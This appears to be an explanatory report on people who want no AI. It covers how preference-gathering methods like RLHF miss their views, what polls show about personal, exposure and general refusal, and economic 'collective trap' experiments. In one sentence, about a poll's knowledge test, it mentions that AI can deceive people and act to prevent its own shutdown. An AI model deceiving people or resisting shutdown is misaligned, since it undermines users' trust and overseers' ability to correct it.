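# People who want no AI: whether and how alignment should count their preference

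## What does it mean to want no AI, and why is it a problem for alignment?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Some people and groups deliberately refuse AI. They may refuse to use it themselves, object to others using it on them, or want nobody to build it at all. This is a problem for alignment because researchers and companies gather people's preferences to decide how an AI system should behave, and a preference that the system not exist offers little guidance on that question, even though it may be as considered as people's other views about how they want to live.

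Translators met this difficulty early. In the essay *The Art of Translation reduced to Data*, Tadhg Mac Eoghain describes doing two kinds of translation work. As a member of a cooperative, Guerrilla Media Collective, he translates without any computer-assisted software. One person translates, another edits, and the two discuss the text. To pay the bills, he also translates into Irish for agencies that serve the European Union, where AI-based tools are part of the job. One agency told him that all its German-to-Irish jobs would now be "post-editing", in which a person corrects a machine's translation, for half the pay. Mac Eoghain replied that he does not do post-editing. The next day he saw several posts online seeking German-to-Irish translators.

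Refusing to use AI does little to protect a translator's work, because customers can still use it. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) compares local labour markets in the United States after Google launched its translation app for phones, and finds that translator employment declined in areas where more people adopted the app. Even if a translation system were aligned as well as anyone could ask, so that it was accurate, polite and candid about its mistakes, Mac Eoghain's objection would still stand. It would probably be stronger, since a more accurate system can do more of the work. Aligning the system this well therefore leaves open what, if anything, the makers of a system "aligned with human values" owe him.

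### How human preferences enter alignment

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides alignment into a technical part, how to build values into a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which values to build in. A system might follow a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, or the person's preferences, interests or moral values. These can differ, as when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, which was not what he intended. Someone who wants no AI system has no instructions for it and no intentions about what it should do, so if their wish fits any of Gabriel's targets, it must fall under preferences, interests or moral values.

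Researchers also differ about whose values they mean. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, describe alignment as keeping AI to the intentions and values of its developers or deployers. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes it as a matter of whether a system's behaviour reflects what matters to its users. Both descriptions leave out people who neither build nor use AI. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone a system will affect. On their definition the translator has standing, meaning that his preferences count.

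In practice, most human preferences reach a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads a prompt and two answers written by a language model, then picks the better answer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The language model then writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well.

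The arithmetic of the scores matters for anyone who wants no AI. In the usual version, developers fit the reward model so that the probability of a person choosing answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Only the difference between them appears. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and it predicts the same 73% if the scores are −8 and −9. So take two people who both find A the better answer. One is glad to have the assistant and the other wishes nobody had built it. They make the same choice, and the data hold no trace of what divides them.

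Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, write that a comparison of answers also leaves out the reason for the choice, how strongly the person feels, and whether they judged by private taste or by an idea of the public good. Evaluators also cannot volunteer a preference that nobody asked about. All of these limits affect refusal, which is often a view about the public good, and evaluators comparing answers are not asked about it.

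Developers can also train a model on written principles, a method called constitutional AI. The model drafts an answer, criticises it in the light of a principle and rewrites it. A model also judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its judgments replace human choices in training the reward model. People then contribute general rules instead of judging single answers, but a rule must still help the model choose between answers, as "Be honest" can. "There should be no such system" gives it no basis for choosing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document of principles for the company's Claude models, touches on whether to build AI at all. Anthropic calls its own decision to develop AI a "calculated bet" and reasons from the condition "if powerful AI is coming regardless". The company thus addresses the question when explaining why it exists, but trains the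 model with the answer already settled.

Surveys that ask the public about alignment can also miss people who want no AI. The PRISM survey gave 1,500 online crowdworkers across 75 countries the prompt "Imagine you are instructing an AI language model how to behave". Respondents wrote freely and could name things they did not want to see. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the replies into about fifty values, led by truthfulness, which 49% requested. None of the categories was for wanting no model, which would have been an odd reply to a prompt about how a model should behave. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about four aims for adjusting what AI produces: accuracy, safety, less bias, and output that pictures society as it ought to be. Germans gave all four less support than Americans did. They may care less about those aims, or some of them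 may not have wanted the systems at all, but four questions about features can't show which explanation is right.

In at least one experiment, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants faced dilemmas between competing values and could decline an AI's help, whether it was to advise them, draft something for them or act for them. The study measured how much more weight each person gave to one of the competing values than to the other. Among people with the weakest priorities, 5% declined advice and 16% declined drafting, compared with 17% and 41% among those with the strongest. When the AI was to act, between 33% and 45% declined, with no clear link to the strength of their priorities. The analysis was exploratory, and declining help in a study is very different from wanting no AI. Still, if the pattern holds elsewhere, developers who learn only from willing users get too little input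 from the people with the strongest priorities.

### Three kinds of refusal

Personal refusal means not wanting to use AI oneself. The cooperative's translators practise it when they work without software. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) studies queer artists who similarly decline to use generative AI. People with this preference can turn an AI feature off or choose a rival product without it, and everyone else can carry on as before.

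Some of the same artists take their work off searchable platforms. Their objection now extends to what other people do with AI, and it starts to become a refusal of exposure, which means not wanting AI used on oneself or in the services and places one depends on. Mac Eoghain heard from a Spanish translator that the European Commission had abruptly replaced many of her freelance colleagues with its own machine translation tool. The Commission's website now has a notice saying that the tool's translations involve no human intervention. A reader who objects to that cannot switch the tool off. They need a human alternative, which the Commission can provide only by continuing to pay translators.

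General refusal goes further and means wanting nobody to build or use AI, or a particular kind of AI. Mac Eoghain mentions a French collective, En Chair et en Os, which has called for a mass boycott of machine translation and gathered nearly 7,000 signatures for its manifesto. A boycott relies on persuasion. If that fails, only a ban will give general refusers what they want, and a ban also binds people who want to keep using the technology.

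Meeting one of these demands may not meet the others. An off switch in every product would not help the reader of the Commission's website. Guaranteeing human translation in every public office would help that reader and some translators, but agencies with private clients could keep halving translators' rates. People also combine these wishes in different ways. Mac Eoghain refuses post-editing, yet he goes on producing translations that he knows will improve the machines, because he has bills to pay. He is a user who still refuses some uses of AI, while many non-users aren't refusing anything.

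That last group is easy to miscount because usage figures don't distinguish people who have thought about AI and decided against it from people who lack a good connection, or the skill or money to use it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found lower AI use in Germany than in the United States, but that finding alone doesn't show how many Germans had decided against using it. The distinction matters because the remedy for poor access is to make AI more available, which is what people who refuse it are trying to get away from.

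Wanting slower development is also different from wanting no AI, though the distinction is less clear. A person who asks for a slower pace accepts that AI will come. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, as calling for a complete stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". This is a conditional form of general refusal. Solving alignment would remove the institute's objection, at least as stated, but it would not answer a translator who objects to losing a craft, or anyone who thinks that some things should happen only between people.

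AI researchers also use the word "refusal" for a model declining a request, such as one for help with a weapon. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tracks refusals of that sort, notes that critical scholars of algorithms already use the word for an act of resistance by marginalised communities. Refusal of AI fits the scholars' usage because it is something people do.

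### Is "build or not" an alignment question?

One answer to the translator is that his complaint may be fair, but alignment is the wrong field to address it. On this view, alignment concerns how AI systems behave, and whether to build them is a political question, just as a structural engineer has to make sure a bridge will stand but the town decides whether it wants one.

There is a good conceptual reason to keep the two apart. Großmann distinguishes a narrow sense of misalignment, in which a system departs from a target set in advance, from a broad sense that also includes harmful results for individuals or society. He warns that the broad sense can become a catch-all explanation for anything that goes wrong. Großmann does not discuss people who want no AI, but his warning applies to their case too. If a system counted as misaligned merely because somebody wished it did not exist, every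 AI system would be misaligned, and the word would no longer distinguish a model that deceives its users from one that does not.

The democratic reason seems at least as strong. Non-users can vote in elections, but companies collect little feedback from them. A company that used its own data to decide whether society should have AI would be settling a public question in private, even if it reached the answer the refusers wanted. Großmann argues that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures, not replace them. That is consistent with leaving the decision whether to build AI to politics, though he does not say this himself.

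The division between how AI behaves and whether it exists is harder to maintain when developers claim more than good behaviour. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that AI companies say they align their models with "human values" without fully specifying what that means. A company that promised only to do what its users ask could justifiably refer Mac Eoghain to his member of parliament, but one that claims to align its models with human values has made a claim about his values too. Behaviour and existence also overlap. Whether an automated helpline transfers a caller to a person on request is a matter of how the system behaves, but it may be the only thing that matters to someone who refuses exposure to AI.

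The rival answer is that alignment with people's values must include the value some of them place on having no AI. Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist idea of alignment, which ties AI to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, from a maximalist one, which aims at the correct or best set. He writes that a system could be safe and reliable and still be far from what people truly desire. Values in this sense concern how the world goes, so it would be strange to limit them to how a chatbot words its replies. Developers count requests for a more polite model, so they need a reason to leave out requests for no model, and the trouble those requests would cause them is a weak reason.

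Work within the field also supports this view. Conitzer and colleagues want alignment to draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. Any such decision depends on the available options, and nothing in the theory prevents one of them from being "do not build or deploy this system". They end by saying that social choice could help determine "which systems we build in the first place". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the term "alignment" more broadly, arguing that aligning AI with human values requires first aligning the economic system with them. If alignment covers the goals of an economy, it is hard to see how it could exclude what that economy builds.

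However, a preference can be counted without being granted, and people who want AI have values too. Gabriel asks how to avoid some people simply imposing their views on others. Refusers can say this happens to them each time an office replaces its staff with a machine, and willing users can say a ban would do the same to them. So the second answer cannot mean that anyone who objects gets a veto, and it does not by itself settle how much the objection should weigh.

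It also runs into a practical limit, because no training step can make a model carry out the wish that it should not exist. Somebody has to take that wish to the people who decide whether to train and release the model. The two answers are therefore closer than they first appear, since both leave the decision to people outside the model. They still disagree about whether only the translator's elected representatives have to answer him, or also the company that says its product is aligned with human values.

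## How many people want no AI, and what exactly do they refuse?

Pollsters rarely ask people whether they want AI to exist. They ask who uses it, whether it is moving too fast and whether it will do harm, so most estimates of how many people refuse AI come from questions about something else. A few recent surveys come closer to asking this. The polling company Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults from 12 to 15 June 2026 for King's College London and the research programme Responsible AI UK. *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) reports that 42% of people deliberately limit how much AI they use, and that 70% think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

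### Limiting one's own use

Someone who says they limit their use of AI might be a programmer who uses a chatbot for code but never for emails, or might have given up AI altogether. People's reasons also vary. The most common, which 29% chose, was concern about data privacy, security and compliance, followed by a preference for doing work the way they do it now, at 22%. A developer could in principle meet the privacy objection with a more private product, but no product improvement would satisfy someone who prefers their current way of working.

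Lack of skill explains part of the rest. Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues (2026), in *AI: the growing UK pushback*, write that rejection of AI "is not simply due to lack of skills". But *The Imminent Burst*, an account of the survey in the King's student newspaper Roar News, lists weak prompting skills among the common reasons, along with AI not working as people would like, and contrasts both with rejection as a political act. So some of the 42% are presumably holding back without having decided against AI, and would use it more if it were easier or better.

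Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain why young adults are wary of AI. In the British survey, Generation Z used AI more regularly than Millennials and Baby Boomers did, yet they were more likely to limit their use and saw more risks than benefits. They may limit their use partly because they have more to cut back on. But young Americans are also more negative on questions that aren't about their own use. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024 and above the 39% for all adults.

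Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, and 51% said they never use an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". Pew then asked these non-users how far each of five possible reasons applied to them. Pew's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports the share who called each one a major reason: 60% were not interested, 54% worried about their personal information, 45% did not trust the accuracy, 29% did not know how to use a chatbot, and 3% thought others would judge them.

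Pew's list of reasons for non-use did not include objecting to AI. A translator who thinks machine translation is destroying a craft would have had to tick "not interested", the same answer as someone who has never felt the need for a chatbot. People could also give more than one reason. The Next Web (2026) reported that 60% of non-users attributed their non-use to disinterest "rather than lack of access or technical ability", but 55% of non-users also gave not knowing how as a major or minor reason, so many people must have given both.

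Even the number of non-users depends heavily on the question. In Pew's survey, 51% said they never use a chatbot. When Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed eight things people might do with AI tools, 27% volunteered that they had never used any. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July how often they had used "or interacted with" AI in the past month, and 21% answered never. Some of the variation is noise. Around the start of April, the polling company YouGov asked two samples of about 1,100 US citizens each the same question about how often they use AI. The share answering "never" was 31% in *AI Usage* (2026) and 26% in *AI* (2026).

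The *AI Usage* survey also has the best available question on personal refusal, because it distinguishes refusing to use AI for a task from not having tried it. YouGov asked whether respondents had ever used AI for various tasks, and those who had not could answer "No, but I would consider it" or "No, and I would not consider it". The share who would not consider it was 20% for looking up the answer to a question, 29% for translating text, 42% for health advice, 52% for writing an email and 69% for companionship. Most people who refuse AI in this sense refuse it for particular tasks.

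### AI in the hands of employers, banks and doctors

The British figure of 70% measures how many people think they could not escape AI, not how many want to. The most direct evidence of how many want to comes from an American survey of 5,154 adults, which researchers led by Rutgers University ran between 5 July and 1 August 2026. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between 45% and 54% say AI should not be used at all in decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Another 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and 26% would do so for parole. Fewer than one in ten would let it decide alone.

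The sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, so it is weaker than Pew's, although the researchers weighted it to match the population. In the same survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool. At least 26% of adults must therefore have used AI and still want it kept out of the decision on which 54% want no AI. A company that counts all its users as satisfied with AI would overlook these people.

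Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March and asked what they would prefer to rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Some 81% chose both the AI and a human, 14% chose only a human and 3% chose only the AI. Because respondents were told to assume the AI was more accurate, the 14% is a rough estimate of how many people want only a human for reasons other than accuracy. It may be too high, since some respondents may not have believed the premise. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interprets the wish for human involvement as a lack of trust in AI.

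People also accepted AI more readily for reading a scan than for judging an applicant or a prisoner. Both surveys offered the option of a human and an AI working together, so that option can't explain the gap, though only Quinnipiac told respondents that the AI would be more accurate. Resistance is higher still to being managed by an AI. Quinnipiac found that 80% would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and assigned their tasks and schedules.

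### AI that nobody should build

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 US adults that included "never" as an answer. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% think "expert-level AI" should never be developed, and another 40% want a halt until developers can prove it controllable and safe. For "superhuman AI", 30% chose "never". Another 34% would allow it only once it is confirmed to be controllable and safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

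According to the pollster's own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that expert-level AI means autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts, for instance in running corporate strategy or teaching university courses. They also read that several companies were working on it and that people disagreed about whether they should. They rated seven possible benefits, such as curing diseases, and six risks, such as mass unemployment. For superhuman AI they rated six of each, and the risks included human extinction. So respondents were judging these more advanced systems rather than the chatbots on their phones, and they had just been thinking about the best and worst that AI might do. Still, the lists were fairly even, and the sponsor's aims alone don't justify dismissing the 17%.

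The summary from the sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, deserves more suspicion. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence", and the institute published this alongside the finding that only 5% support the status quo of unregulated development. His 95% includes everyone who wanted a ban, but also the roughly 11% of respondents who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes and another 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous.

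In the same poll, 71% of people who scored high on a test of what AI can already do opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of those who scored low. This appears to show that people who understand AI are warier of it, but the score may partly measure concern. The test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who follow warnings about AI would do well on those items.

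The Future of Life Institute's next poll, *New Poll* (2026), used a different format. In February, 1,004 likely US voters chose between pairs of opposing statements, and more than eight in ten backed human oversight and rejected careless development. Few people will choose carelessness over caution, so majorities of that size are little evidence of how many people want no AI.

Other polls suggest that support for an outright stop is limited. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from a technology-policy think tank, reported that a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more UK adults opposed than supported, although just 21% thought creating superintelligence was a good idea. In September 2026, after a month of public alarm about AI, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The exception is Live Science's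 *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, in which 46% of 1,787 readers wanted to stop AI development now, but these readers chose to answer a website's question about runaway superintelligence and don't represent the public.

Support for banning particular uses is much higher. YouGov asked what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do, and 54% said they should not be allowed to give medical information, even if they stop short of a definitive diagnosis. The figure was 45% for personalised legal advice and 34% for investment advice. Fewer people, 42%, ruled out asking AI for health advice themselves. The two questions were worded differently, but some people evidently want to ban a use that they haven't ruled out for themselves.

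Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, is mostly not a general refusal of AI. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. In the summer survey, heavy AI users were almost as likely to be opposed (60%) as people who had not used AI in the past month (64%). When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. It did not offer opposition to AI as a reason, so we can't tell from its figures how many opponents object to AI itself.

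### Four answers that headlines merge

Stone (2026) complains in *The UK AI Compass* that people still discuss public opinion on AI "in remarkably crude terms", as either for or against it. News coverage often does the same. *Fortune*'s article on an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters was titled *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026). In that poll, 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 56% used AI platforms such as ChatGPT (Gizmodo, 2026). At least 13% must have done both, and the headline's "hate" describes them poorly.

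Polls consistently find that most respondents think AI is developing too fast, but people who want it to slow down may still expect to live with it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports in full Pew's February survey, which asked whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Some 63% said too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a figure of 64% for a similar question, which the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, put to 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. In a March Ipsos poll cited by the campaign group Public Citizen, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. The same memo, *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, puts the heading "80% of Voters Say Go Slow" above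 a Fox News poll in which eight in ten favoured a "careful approach", which is not the same as a slow one. Wanting AI developed slowly or carefully does not amount to wanting no AI.

"More harm than good" is a judgement about effects, and people's answers vary a great deal with the wording. In one common format, nearly everyone picks a side, as in an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, reported in WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Other pollsters offer a middle option.

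| US poll, 2026 | What people judged | Middle answer | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, via WOND Radio | Good or bad for society | None reported | 57% | 42% |
| Quinnipiac University | Harm or good in day-to-day life | None reported | 55% | 34% |
| YouGov | Effects on society | "Neither", 17% | 46% | 31% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Impact on society over 20 years | "Equally" both, 31% | 40% | 16% |
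| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Impact on the US over 10 years | "Equal", 35% | 39% | 18% |
| Gallup | Harm or good | Equal amounts, 52% | 39% | 9% |

The middle answer probably explains why Gallup and Quinnipiac, which asked similar-sounding questions, are 16 points apart on harm and 25 points apart on good. It can't explain the whole spread among the polls, because they differ in other ways too. Someone could quote the 57% or the 9% to argue that Americans reject AI, or point out that Gallup's 39% is a minority to argue the opposite. People who expect harm also don't necessarily want no AI. In the October poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally.

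People who say "I limit my use" are describing their own behaviour, which doesn't establish what they want for everyone else. Annenberg's figures show only a loose connection between the two. Of the people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected its impact on the country to be negative, but 37% expected equal good and harm or weren't sure. Heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day, were as likely to expect a positive impact as a negative one (29% each). People may avoid AI because they dislike it, or using it may make them less negative, and the comparison can't show which.

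People can believe AI should not exist anywhere and still use it themselves. Roar News quotes one respondent to the British survey who felt unable to get by without AI and wrote, "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn’t a thing". A usage survey would count this person as a daily user, and the question about limiting use might miss them too.

### A range for each kind of refusal

A reasonable estimate is that 6% to 20% of US adults personally refuse to use AI for any purpose. The upper limit comes from YouGov, where 20% rejected AI for looking up an answer, as anyone who rejected it for every purpose would. Pew's survey gives the same limit, since 51% of adults never use chatbots and 40% of those say they are "not at all likely" to start within a year. Some of them may just not know how. Even if all the non-users who gave that as a major reason were in this group, removing them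 would leave 11% of non-users, or about 6% of all adults. The range excludes people who use AI against their wishes, and there may be many, since 31% of employed adults in the Rutgers survey said their job requires it. Refusal of particular tasks ranges from 20% to about 70%, and the 42% in the UK who limit their use fall somewhere in between.

The share of people who refuse to be exposed to AI depends on the use. It ranges from 14% for a medical scan, assuming the AI is more accurate, through about half for decisions on jobs, loans and parole, to 80% for an AI boss. The surveys asked about one use at a time. None asked whether people want a human alternative in every service they depend on, or whether they would wait longer or pay more to keep one. Those answers would matter to an office deciding whether to keep its staff.

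In one poll, 17% to 30% of Americans said they would never allow advanced AI, depending on how advanced it is. A sponsor with a stake in the result commissioned that poll a year ago, before the public alarm of autumn 2026. There is no trustworthy figure for how many people refuse AI as it exists now. A good poll would ask about the systems people already use, offer "slower", "only with safeguards" and "not at all" as separate answers, and explain what people would give up under each. It would also distinguish people who want no AI for themselves from people who want none only if nobody else has it either. Economists can test for the second preference by asking what people would pay.

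These ranges also cover only two countries. Companies offer the same models in countries where nobody has asked the public even these imperfect questions.

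## Does using AI show that someone wants it to exist?

Many people who say they want less AI, or none, use it anyway. One response to the polls is therefore to trust what people do over what they say. Under what economists call revealed preference, someone who freely chooses a thing must prefer having it to going without. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), and most of them use it by choice. So, the argument goes, more than a billion people want AI to exist, and their choices should outweigh the complaints of people who say they don't.

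*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each amount, it estimates that the average user would want $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Half of users would give up AI for about $11, but 12% turned down even $500, so a minority of enthusiasts accounts for much of the average. The offers were hypothetical, but most users evidently value AI enough to want some payment for giving it up.

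Whether people use AI doesn't prove whether they want it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* puts use of generative AI at 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, but many non-users, as noted earlier, aren't refusing anything.

The bigger problem is that each user decides whether to use AI in a world where everyone else still has it. Nobody gets to choose between a world with AI and a world without it. Similarly, a person at a concert who stands up to see over the row in front may still prefer that everyone sit.

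### How a collective trap works

In a collective trap, people use a product because others do, even though they would prefer that it did not exist. Suppose a student is deciding whether to use AI for coursework, and the teacher grades students against each other. The invented numbers below show the student's well-being compared with what it would be if nobody in the class used AI.

| | Classmates use AI | Classmates don't use AI |
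|---|---|---|
| Student uses AI | −2 | +3 |
| Student doesn't use AI | −6 | 0 |

At first nobody uses AI and the student is at 0. Using it puts the student ahead of the class, at +3. The classmates have the same incentive, and as they start using it, anyone who doesn't falls towards −6. Once everyone uses AI, nobody is ahead, but they may all be learning less, which leaves each of them at −2. If the student alone stopped, they would drop from −2 to −6. Someone who observes the student's choice will conclude that AI is worth 4 to the student. That is correct if the classmates keep using it, but the student would be better off if nobody had it.

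Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, published in the *American Economic Review*, turn this into two measures. Let u(1, X) be a person's well-being when they use a product and a share X of other people use it too, and u(0, X) their well-being when they abstain. Leaving the price aside,

value of using it = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of its existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

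A person is in a trap when using AI leaves them better off than abstaining while others use it, but worse off than if it didn't exist. The two comparisons differ only by the effect of other people's use on someone who abstains. Economists usually assume this effect is zero. If they are right, revealed preference works, and people who use a product are better off because it exists. If other people's use hurts those who abstain, the argument can fail. Mac Eoghain, the translator who refused post-editing, is a plausible example of someone it hurts. How common such cases are is an empirical question.

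### What students would pay for everyone to quit

Bursztyn and colleagues looked for traps in social media. In the summer of 2023, they recruited American college students, and their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. They asked each user for three valuations.

They first asked how much money the student would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The survey offered a series of choices between deactivating for a given sum and keeping the account, adjusting the sum until it found the student's price to within $20. A computer would set the actual offer independently of the answers, so students who exaggerated couldn't get more money and risked missing a payment they would have been glad to accept.

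The second valuation was the same, except that the researchers would also have asked all the other participating students at the university to deactivate for money.

For the third measure, students chose between having all participants, including themselves, deactivate for four weeks and having everyone stay on. Those who wanted everyone off then chose between the shared break and having everyone stay on while they themselves received some cash. The most cash they would turn down is what they would pay for the shared break. To keep sympathy for classmates from affecting the answer, the researchers explained that each of the other students would receive exactly the amount that student needed to deactivate.

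| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

Non-users would pay more than users to have everyone else quit TikTok ($65) or Instagram ($39), though only 25 people in the Instagram sample were non-users.

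The TikTok averages fit the payoff table. If a campus without TikTok counts as 0, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24. Quitting alone is $55 worse, or −$79. Staying on after the others have quit is worth about +$39, so an agreement to quit together would probably be fragile, because the average user would still be tempted to stay on after everyone else had quit.

Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having TikTok on campus, but only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having Instagram there. Most Instagram users would therefore not pay to be rid of it, even though the average value was negative.

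The researchers ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps, which people should be able to give up without missing much socially. Students valued the apps positively even when everyone would lose them, so the method does not automatically produce negative answers. But students also valued Maps significantly less when asked about everyone quitting than when asked about quitting alone. The researchers suggest that some students dislike big technology companies or other people's phone use. If so, the same dislike may explain part of the fall for TikTok and Instagram.

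Students also gave several reasons for staying. Among users who would prefer a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they feared missing out. But a third of those TikTok users mentioned addiction, and someone who can't stop scrolling might want the app gone even if none of their friends had it.

The sample probably overstates how many students would like to be rid of the platforms. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and the Instagram users who declined were less likely to want a world without the platform (39%, against 57% of those who agreed). The researchers also said they would carry out the shared break only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, and they never did. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of success at 45% on average, so they seem to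 have taken the question seriously, but nobody paid for a campus-wide break or lived through one.

A month without TikTok on campus is also very different from TikTok not existing. When the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would give up money for a shared month off. For Instagram, more users preferred a world without it (57%) than would give up money for a shared month off (46%). The direct question involved no money, but it comes closer to asking whether people want the product to exist, and by that measure most TikTok users did.

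### Parents who would prefer no AI at school

Three of the same economists later tested for a trap with AI. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18. In the main one, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to the AI model Claude, worth $60, for their child's education. One in a hundred parents would receive either the subscription or cash, depending on their answer. Each parent answered four times, supposing that 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Parents would pay $1.83 more for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers, a rise of about $11, or more than 60%, from the lowest scenario to the highest.

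Before naming a price, all the parents read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. About half, chosen at random, also read a warning that high-school students in a field experiment who had used GPT for learning scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning when later tested without it.

On average, parents who read the warning went from expecting AI to improve thinking skills to expecting it to damage them. Yet they would pay only 36 cents less than the other parents, a difference that could easily be chance. The warning did make parents more likely to want AI kept from all students. When asked whether they would prefer it "if no student was allowed to use AI tools" and students learned as they had before, 57% of parents who had read the warning said yes, compared with 44% of those who had not.

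Of the 993 parents, 458 (46%) preferred that no student use AI but let their own teenager use it. Judged by use alone, all of these families would appear to want AI. Asked to explain, about 20% of these parents wrote that their child would otherwise fall behind or needed to keep up, the most common kind of answer. The researchers consider this an underestimate because short written replies are hard to classify. Some of the others did not describe a trap. About 13% allowed AI only outside schoolwork, and another 13% allowed only limited or supervised use. The share of all 993 parents in a trap is therefore between 9%, counting only those who mentioned keeping up, and 46%.

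Parents might also pay more when other families use AI because they take that as a sign that AI is good. To check this, the team told some of 674 parents that 40% of teenagers in a sample from their state used AI, and told the rest that 80% did. The higher figure made no significant difference to how parents rated the product, how important they thought AI skills were or whether they wanted a ban, so social pressure is the better explanation.

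The finding that warnings don't reduce demand is less secure. In a second experiment, with 999 parents from the United States, Canada and Britain, the researchers left out the sentence about AI's benefits. The warning then lowered what parents would pay by about $4, from an average of about $22, and made them less responsive to other teenagers' use. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, the version published in *PNAS*, reports in its abstract only that risk information has little effect on demand. That seems true when parents also have the benefits in mind, as many will, but the second experiment suggests that the information can reduce demand when they don't.

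These results may not extend to AI in general. The parents came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research, and only about half of those who reached a comprehension question answered it correctly and stayed in the study. A trap is also likely in school, because students compete for grades and places. The question about a ban involved no money and covered only students, so a parent could say yes and still be glad to have AI at work. One paragraph moved the result from 44% to 57%, so many parents probably don't have a settled view.

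Both sets of experiments also come from overlapping teams. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Product market traps in social media* that some of them founded Nomo, a company that encourages people to take breaks from social media together. It would be good for other researchers to repeat the experiments, though this is no reason to reject the findings.

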